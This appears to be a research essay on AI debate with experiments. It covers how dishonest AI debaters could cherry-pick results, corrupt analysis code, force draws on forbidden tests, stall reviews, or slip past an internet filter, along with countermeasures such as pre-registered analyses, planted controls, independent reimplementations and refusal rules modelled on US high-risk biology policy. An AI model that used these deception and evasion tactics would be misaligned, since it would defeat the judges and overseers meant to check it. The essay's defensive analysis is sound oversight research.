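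Some of the lost tasks can be recovered. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. If the planner reads something untrusted, the system blocks it from taking consequential actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the planner and lets a separate model extract only what the planner needs, in a restricted format. With the security rules in force, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed more tasks than a basic planner, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. This is encouraging for an executor, whose plans are usually simpler than an office assistant's.

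### Agree on the analysis before the run

A debater can still reinterpret a result that has gone against it, even with a restricted output or a separate reader. Suppose the judge has complete results for 20 kinds of task and three measures of cheating, for 60 comparisons in total. If the change in training had no effect, and each comparison had a 5% chance of looking favourable by luck, at least one would look favourable about 95% of the time. The comparisons overlap in practice, so the real figure would be somewhat lower. A debater that chooses a comparison after seeing the results can therefore nearly always find one to cite.

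To prevent this, both debaters and the judge can agree on four things before the run:

- which tasks the executor will draw from, and how
- what counts as cheating
- when to leave out a failed run
- which counts mean that each debater wins

The smallest version of the code experiment already has most of such a plan. It uses 15 random tasks, and the opponent wins if the count is eight or more. The rule on failed runs matters because a debater that could exclude four runs afterwards could reduce a count of 11 to 7 and deny the opponent the win.

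With a fixed plan, the judge can't decide the debate using a pattern that nobody predicted, such as the new model cheating only in one programming language, although the pattern might justify another test. People also can't correct an obvious mistake in the analysis once they have seen the results, so a mistake may waste the run.

This defence works well against a debater that has to search the results for something favourable, but much less well against one that knows beforehand what the results will show. The proposer in the code example could openly commit to short tasks before the run and win with no further tricks, unless somebody questions the plan itself.

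### Let the opponent add a control

The opposing debater is in the best position to notice what an experiment leaves out, since it has a reason to look. The judge can let it add one control condition, a comparison whose result would show whether the proposer's interpretation of the main result is correct.

In the enzyme example, the opponent could ask for a tube without enzyme. If that tube also changes colour, the reading does not measure the enzyme. In the code example, the opponent could ask for the same number of long tasks, which would show the judge that cheating had not decreased on those tasks.

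Controls can also expose a corrupted program. The executor could secretly add ten pieces of work in which its own staff cheated in known ways. If the proposer's program overlooks a fifth of these cases, the chance that it misses at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The planted work has to look like the rest, or a hostile program could count it correctly and miscount everything else.

Each control uses runs that could have made the main comparison more precise. If an executor will run only 30 tasks, the control might take 15 of them. A losing opponent could also keep demanding controls to delay the decision. Allowing one control per debater, and agreeing in advance how to interpret its result, limits both the runs used and the delay.

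### Repeat the run with different code

The executor can also have someone who hasn't seen the proposer's program write a second one from the agreed description of the test, then run both on the same work. If the proposer's program hides cheating, the two counts should differ.

If three independent programs each produce a count, the executor can take the middle one, so a single corrupted program cannot push the result outside the range of the other two. *From Models to Services* describes RobustRAG, which applies similar reasoning to documents. It has a model answer a question from each document separately and then combines the answers, so a limited number of corrupted documents provably cannot change the outcome.

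This protection depends on the three programs being written independently. If copies of one model write all three, they may all misunderstand the description in the same way. Repeating the experiment from a written description also loses any detail the description leaves out, such as how the original program treats borderline cases. If the counts disagree because of such a detail, the judge has no usable result until somebody finds the cause. And if the test itself is misleading, three correct programs will all reproduce the misleading result.

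### How reliable are judges?

Even with these precautions, a judge still has to decide whether the test was fair, and the evidence on how well judges do this is mixed.

The best results come from debates between people. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023), judges answered hard questions from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY about stories they had not read. The debaters, many of them from a university debating team, could choose misleading quotations but couldn't falsify them. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. With a single adviser, 52% of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

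So an opponent helps against selective evidence, but only if it finds what was left out. In 46% of the judges' mistakes after debates, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or quotation. In a third of the mistakes, the judge had stopped the debate too early. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate in which each side took three short turns, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser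 made no significant difference.

AI judges varied from model to model. The table shows five of them, without any belief that the researchers had told them to hold.

| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
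| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The contrast with people is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because most of these models already knew the answers and had less to gain. Telling the models to hold a correct or mistaken belief brought their starting accuracy down to about 50%, and debate then helped some of them significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. But Claude Sonnet 4, when told to hold a mistaken belief, fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, so the debate made it more confident in its error or at least no easier to correct. An executor can't assume that a model that answers questions well will also judge debates well.

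Using several human judges seems to help. When small groups of people voted independently after a debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and to 65.3% when more confident people's votes had more weight. Discussing the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was also a useful signal. People who were at least 85% sure were right 75% of the time, although they gave only 27.6% of the judgments.

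These figures may be too optimistic for a debate about an experiment, because the debaters were instructed to argue for a side but not trained against these particular judges. The paper cites a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues that varied juries might reduce the harm from judges' systematic errors. Its own results give some support to variety. Panels of seven different AI judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion, while panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. Copies are an especially poor choice for reading experimental results, because an injected instruction that works on one will probably work on all seven.

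## When should an experiment be refused, and who then wins the debate?

An executor can refuse to run an experiment that it can't contain or whose result it can't trust. Refusing avoids those risks, but it also affects who wins the debate. A debater that knows which experiments the executor will refuse can make claims that only those experiments could disprove.

The executor therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which experiments it will refuse to run and how the judge will score the debate after a refusal. Biologists have long experience of deciding which experiments not to run. The scoring problem is specific to debate, and debate researchers have made only a few remarks relevant to it.

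### Rules that already stop experiments

In the US, institutions that receive support from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and do research with recombinant or synthetic DNA must have a biosafety committee to review the work. The current rules are almost 50 years old. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and removes some of the paperwork for low-risk research. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the draft would apply to work that may endanger human health and involves materials such as disease-causing agents, genetically modified cells or toxins. Both the current rules and the draft are based on what the laboratory handles, so a protocol written by an AI debater would need the same review as one written by a scientist.

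Research that could make a germ more dangerous faces a stricter rule, which has changed twice since 2024. A 2024 policy covered dual-use research (useful work that someone could also use to do harm) and pathogens altered in ways that might let them cause a pandemic. In May 2025, an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes biological agents more harmful. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) explained to researchers how the agency would end or suspend such projects.

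The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy in July 2026. Federal agencies may no longer fund research with a biological agent that meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily, and it must be capable of significant harm to society. Research that only might lead to such an outcome can still get money after a review:

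1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the work meets either definition.
2. If it may, a committee of at least five experts with no conflict of interest helps the scientist to weigh the risks and benefits, and to change the experiment so that it stays out of the banned category.
3. An independent body serving the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides.

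The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered. By the audit condition derived earlier, a 25% audit rate deters a false statement only if the loss from being caught is more than three times the gain from lying. The maximum penalty, five years without federal life-science funding, probably meets that condition for most laboratories.

CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules, describes the main change as a move from lists of pathogens to the consequences of the research. This suits AI-designed experiments, because a new design may not resemble anything on a list. But judging consequences is harder than checking a list. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion.

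The policy covers an AI-designed agent once somebody plans to make it. The ban doesn't cover purely computational work, even if it produces a design for a new biological agent, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a government list. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor research that combines AI and biology. The Center for Health Security (2025) had recommended going further by extending oversight to computational research and private companies.

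Two debaters could therefore design a dangerous agent and argue about it without breaking the rule, which would apply only when a laboratory planned to make the agent. A human scientist would then have to sign the statement about a design they might not understand.

The ban covers only federal money. In November 2026, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still listed the July policy as current and noted that stopping all such research would take new legislation. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until the agency sets its own detailed requirements, and searches up to late 2026 found none.

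Scientists have also called for a halt to work on creating mirror organisms before anyone was able to make one. These organisms would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The July 2026 policy bars the use of federal money to create mirror organisms. The most direct way to test whether a mirror bacterium could spread would be to create one, so a debate on that question would have to proceed without that test.

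AI developers are beginning to set conditions of their own. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. That would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to start the run, whereas the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in 2026 came after agents had already reached outside systems. A developer writing a safety case before training has to predict how the model will behave without being able to test it, because it doesn't exist yet. If the developer also approves its own case, it has a conflict of interest that the July policy forbids on a laboratory's review committee.

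### Weighing the answer against the worst outcome

An executor could use either of two simple rules. Under a value rule, it runs an experiment if the answer is worth more than the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Under a limit rule, it refuses any experiment whose worst possible harm exceeds a fixed limit, however unlikely that harm is.

The table shows how both apply to three invented experiments, with a limit of $100 million. For simplicity, each experiment either does no harm or causes its worst outcome.

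| Experiment | Value of the answer | Worst outcome | Chance of it | Expected harm | Value rule | Limit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the new model on 15 tasks, offline | $20,000 | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | Run | Run |
| Give the new model unrestricted internet access | $2 million | $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | Run | Refuse |
| Heat the enzyme in tightly sealed tubes | $500 | $50,000 | 1 in 10 | $5,000 | Refuse | Run |

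The internet test shows why an executor might prefer a limit. The test easily passes the value rule because the answer is worth 20 times the expected harm. But that figure relies on a probability that nobody can measure well and that the proposer has an incentive to understate. Suppose the executor is 99% confident in its estimate but allows a 1% chance that it has missed something and the true risk is one in two. The overall risk is then about 0.51%, the expected harm is $5.1 million, and the test fails the value rule too. The worst outcome is usually easier to estimate than its probability, because it depends mostly on what the experiment can reach. Much of a billion-dollar loss would also fall on people who never agreed to the test.

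The best argument for the value rule is that refusing an experiment can also do harm, which a limit rule doesn't count. Suppose that without the internet test, the company has a 1% chance of releasing a model that does the same $1 billion of damage, and that the test would prevent this. Refusing the test then causes $10 million in expected harm, a hundred times as much as running it.

A strict limit rule would also mean refusing almost every experiment, because nearly any experiment could conceivably end in disaster. For example, a heater might start a fire that destroys a $200 million building. In practice the limit has to exclude far-fetched outcomes, so the rule still depends on probability. The U.S. Government took this approach when it defined research that "has the potential" for a banned outcome. Experts must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and outcomes that are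 technically possible but highly unlikely don't count.

That is a reasonable test for proposals from ordinary scientists, but a hostile designer could look for dangerous experiments that experts would think highly unlikely to cause harm. For an untrusted debater, it seems safer to base the limit on what the equipment and the network physically allow. An experiment within that limit should also have to pass the value rule, since the limit rule alone would let the executor burst $50,000 worth of tubes to learn something worth $500.

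### Scoring a test that nobody will run

Suppose Alice claims the new model would behave well with unrestricted internet access, Bob claims it would cheat, and the executor refuses to run the test. The judge could score the debate in at least five ways, and a dishonest debater could exploit each.

| Scoring rule | Its attraction | How a dishonest debater would exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The debate is a draw | It punishes nobody for a question that nobody can answer | When it is losing, it steers the argument to a claim that only a forbidden test could settle |
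| The proposer of the test loses | It discourages dangerous proposals | It makes a false claim and waits, because its opponent would have to propose the forbidden test to disprove it |
| The side that needs the test loses | It makes debaters support what they claim | It denies a true claim and insists that only the forbidden test could prove it |
| The judge uses the remaining evidence | It still produces an answer | It chooses a false answer that the available evidence happens to support |
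| The executor runs a safer test instead | It keeps some threat of being caught | It asks for a dangerous test because it knows that the obvious substitute will favour its claim |

A draw looks neutral, but it can make lying profitable. Suppose an honest debater expects 0 against an honest opponent. A liar wins with probability *w*, reaches a forbidden test and draws with probability *s*, and otherwise loses. Its expected reward is

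*w* − (1 − *s* − *w*) = 2*w* + *s* − 1.

Lying is therefore worthwhile when 2*w* + *s* is greater than 1. If there are no draws, the liar has to win more than half the time. If it can force a draw in 90% of debates, it only has to win more than 5% of all debates.

Draws cause a further problem in Kovařík and Carey's basic model, which breaks ties at random. If one debater is right and the other wrong, the judge adopts the wrong answer after half of all draws. Kovařík and Carey also allow for a variant in which the judge can ignore suspicious or uninformative debates. That variant is better here because nobody then acts on an answer chosen at random.

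A small penalty could stop a liar from gaining by forcing draws. If the liar wins 8% of its debates, draws 90% and loses 2%, scoring each draw as −0.07 for the liar and +0.07 for its opponent brings the liar's expected reward just below 0. But the judge has to know which debater steered the argument to the forbidden test. Irving and colleagues suggested that judges could punish misleading behaviour once the opponent exposes it, even if the debate never answers the original question. Judges could do the same when a debater replaces a claim the executor could test with one it couldn't.

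Deciding the debate on the remaining evidence is a harder rule to fix. Suppose that evidence points the wrong way in 5% of disputes. A judge who followed it would seem to be right 95% of the time, but a debater that knew which disputes made up the 5% could lie only in those, and the judge would have no test to catch it.

One precaution is to publish the refusal rule and have each debater give an answer and name a permitted test that could count against that answer. For example, Alice might accept that her claim is wrong if the new model cheats on copies of websites inside the sandbox. The judge would give little weight to an answer that no permitted test could count against. A safer substitute test also becomes more useful, because both debaters accept it before they know that the executor will refuse the original test.

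The judge could also keep the case open and correct the score if a refused test is later run. Some tests that are too dangerous today will become safe when somebody builds a better sandbox or a smaller version of the experiment. If 5% of refused tests eventually run, a debater who lies risks exposure even on a forbidden subject. By the audit condition, the penalty would have to be more than 19 times what the lie gained to deter lying. A reward that changes months later is of little use in training unless the developers save the debate and train on it again.

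### Winning by showing that nobody can know

Sometimes the correct answer is that the judge can't find out. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance if it successfully argues that its ignorance is justified. Otherwise, debaters would have to answer confidently when a question is too hard for them, and the judge couldn't tell those answers from well-founded ones.

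In their holiday example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob can defeat this by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. They also give a more exact example, in which the debate is about a long board game and lasts 100 moves. Alice says the game will take too long to resolve in that time. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable. If he doesn't, Alice has justified her ignorance.

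A debate about experiments could work similarly. Alice claims that no permitted experiment can settle the dispute, and Bob has, say, three chances to name one. Both debaters predict the result of each experiment he names. If their predictions clearly differ, the executor runs the experiment and the debate continues. If Bob uses up his chances without finding such an experiment, the judge accepts "unknown" as the answer.

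Kovařík and Carey's definition of an experiment, in which *e*(*w*) is the set of worlds that the judge can't rule out, makes this more precise. A refusal rule leaves the judge with a smaller collection of permitted experiments. Two worlds, *w*₁ and *w*₂, are then impossible to tell apart by experiment if

*e*(*w*₁) = *e*(*w*₂) for every permitted *e*.

If the heater is unsafe to leave on, for example, the laboratory might permit only the earlier five-minute test, which can't show whether the enzyme would survive a day's use. "Unknown" is then a justified answer, but other evidence may still make one outcome more likely. If nine in ten similar enzymes last all day, a debater could defend 90% as its answer, which gives the judge more information than "unknown".

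A dishonest debater can abuse this too. Whenever Bob proposes a safe test, Alice can predict the same result as Bob but claim that the real world would be different. If Bob proposes copied websites, she can agree that the model will cheat on the copies but claim it would behave well on the real internet. Sometimes that will be true, since a model may recognise a test. The judge therefore has to ask why the copy would give a different result, and whether Alice would have to give up anything if her explanation were wrong.

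Irving and colleagues warned that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. How often debaters plead ignorance depends partly on the reward. Suppose a debater gets +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for a successful plea of ignorance. Leaving aside what the opponent does, a debater that is right with probability *q* expects 2*q* − 1 from answering, so it will answer only if *q* is greater than (1 + *r*)/2. When *r* is 0, it answers whenever it is more than 50% sure. When *r* is 0.6, it needs to be more than 80% sure, so the judge never hears an answer that the debater thinks is 75% likely to be right.

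The designer can only partly check whether the balance is right. Irving and colleagues pointed out that it is easy to see when debaters plead ignorance so often that the debates are useless, but much harder to notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and instead gave a confident answer that its opponent couldn't defeat. Each new kind of experiment that the executor refuses gives debaters another honest reason to plead ignorance and another subject on which overconfident answers go unpunished.

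### Can debaters argue about whether a test is safe?

The debaters may know more than the executor about an experiment's dangers, so the judge has good reason to hear them. But a debate about safety may depend on a fact that somebody has to test.

Suppose the executor considers the internet test after all, with a filter meant to let the model read websites but not change them. Bob claims that the model could get around the filter. Alice proposes testing this by having another AI agent try. Bob replies that this agent might succeed and reach the real internet. The executor would then need a second barrier, and the debaters could disagree about whether it would hold. Each safety debate can lead to another experiment, which needs its own safety debate.

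The regress ends on its own if the experiments become less dangerous. The executor could test the filter on an isolated network with no real websites behind it, where a breach would do little harm. If each test's worst outcome is a tenth of the one before, six steps reduce it from $1 billion to $1,000. But nothing guarantees that the danger will shrink this way. An isolated network may not reveal a flaw that appears only on the real internet, and for mirror bacteria, the safety test might be as dangerous as the original experiment.

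An executor can impose a stopping point in several ways:

- It can keep a list of experiments that need no safety debate, such as reading existing records or running the enzyme protocol within fixed limits.
- It can require every safety test to have a much smaller worst outcome than the experiment it is meant to check.
- It can allow one safety debate per experiment and refuse if serious doubt remains.
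- It can give a person or panel with no stake in the debate the final decision by a deadline.

Government review ends in the last of these ways. The independent body hears the case and makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. This settles who has to act despite any remaining uncertainty about the danger.

Debaters can exploit a stopping point too. A debater that expects to lose the test will try to create doubt if doubt leads to refusal, and will stall if missing the deadline does. Kovařík and Carey identified this incentive to stall even in their simple model of debate. A proposer that wants a refusal can also run out the clock by submitting an experiment too complicated to review in time. The judge can reduce these incentives by scoring the safety debate separately, and by using new debaters that don't know which answer the experiment is likely to support.

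Letting a persuasive debater talk the executor out of its limits would also be dangerous. It would be safer if a safety debate could block an experiment that the fixed rules permit, but never allow one that they forbid. A dishonest debater who won the safety debate could then, at most, cause an unnecessary refusal or win approval for an experiment whose worst outcome is already within the limit.

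A debater that explains exactly why a protocol is dangerous might teach readers how to cause the harm. Under U.S. Government policy, the harm that research can do to society may include an "information hazard". For biology and computer security, the opponent should therefore send its explanation to a small group of vetted reviewers, and the judge should see only their decision. The judge then has to trust the reviewers, but the explanation does not circulate beyond them.

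### What does it cost to refuse too much?

Microbiologists have argued that the July 2026 policy will stop valuable work. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which predicted that shutting down such broadly defined research would impede the response to future outbreaks. An officer of the society said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports similar concerns from infectious-disease and biosafety experts. These predictions are informed, but they don't measure the harm the ban has done, and many of the people making them work in the affected field.

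The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, supports the policy and asks its critics for one example in which the banned kind of research helped produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. He distinguishes this research from the study of dangerous viruses that already exist in nature, and thinks it would be irresponsible to neglect the latter. When Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, scientists could reassure the public because earlier research had shown that the virus spreads between people only with difficulty. His example supports the value of risky research that the policy permits, and suggests that a vague rule could do damage if it discouraged such work by mistake.

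Delay is easier to document than lost discoveries. NIH began suspending projects in 2025, and in July 2026 it was still holding those flagged as potentially dangerous. Some may turn out to be acceptable, and their researchers will then have lost more than a year. The policy's penalties could also easily lead cautious institutions to stop more projects than they need to. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose funding for up to five years, but the policy sets no penalty for halting a harmless project.

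If harmful experiments are rare, most of the experiments that even an accurate reviewer refuses will be harmless. Suppose debaters propose 10,000 experiments and one in a thousand is harmful. A reviewer that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the others will stop nine harmful experiments and about 500 harmless ones, so 98% of its refusals will be mistakes. If each harmless experiment is worth $2,000, those mistakes cost $1 million, or about $111,000 for every harmful experiment stopped. That is worth paying if a harmful experiment could do $1 billion of damage, but not if it could only waste a day in the laboratory.

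An executor can measure its own wrongful refusals more directly than a government can. It can mix protocols it has already run without harm into a set of new proposals and count how many of them its reviewers refuse. A protocol may still carry risk even if past runs were harmless, so some of those refusals may be justified. But if reviewers regularly refused experiments that the executor had run hundreds of times without harm, it would have good reason to relax the rule for that kind of experiment.
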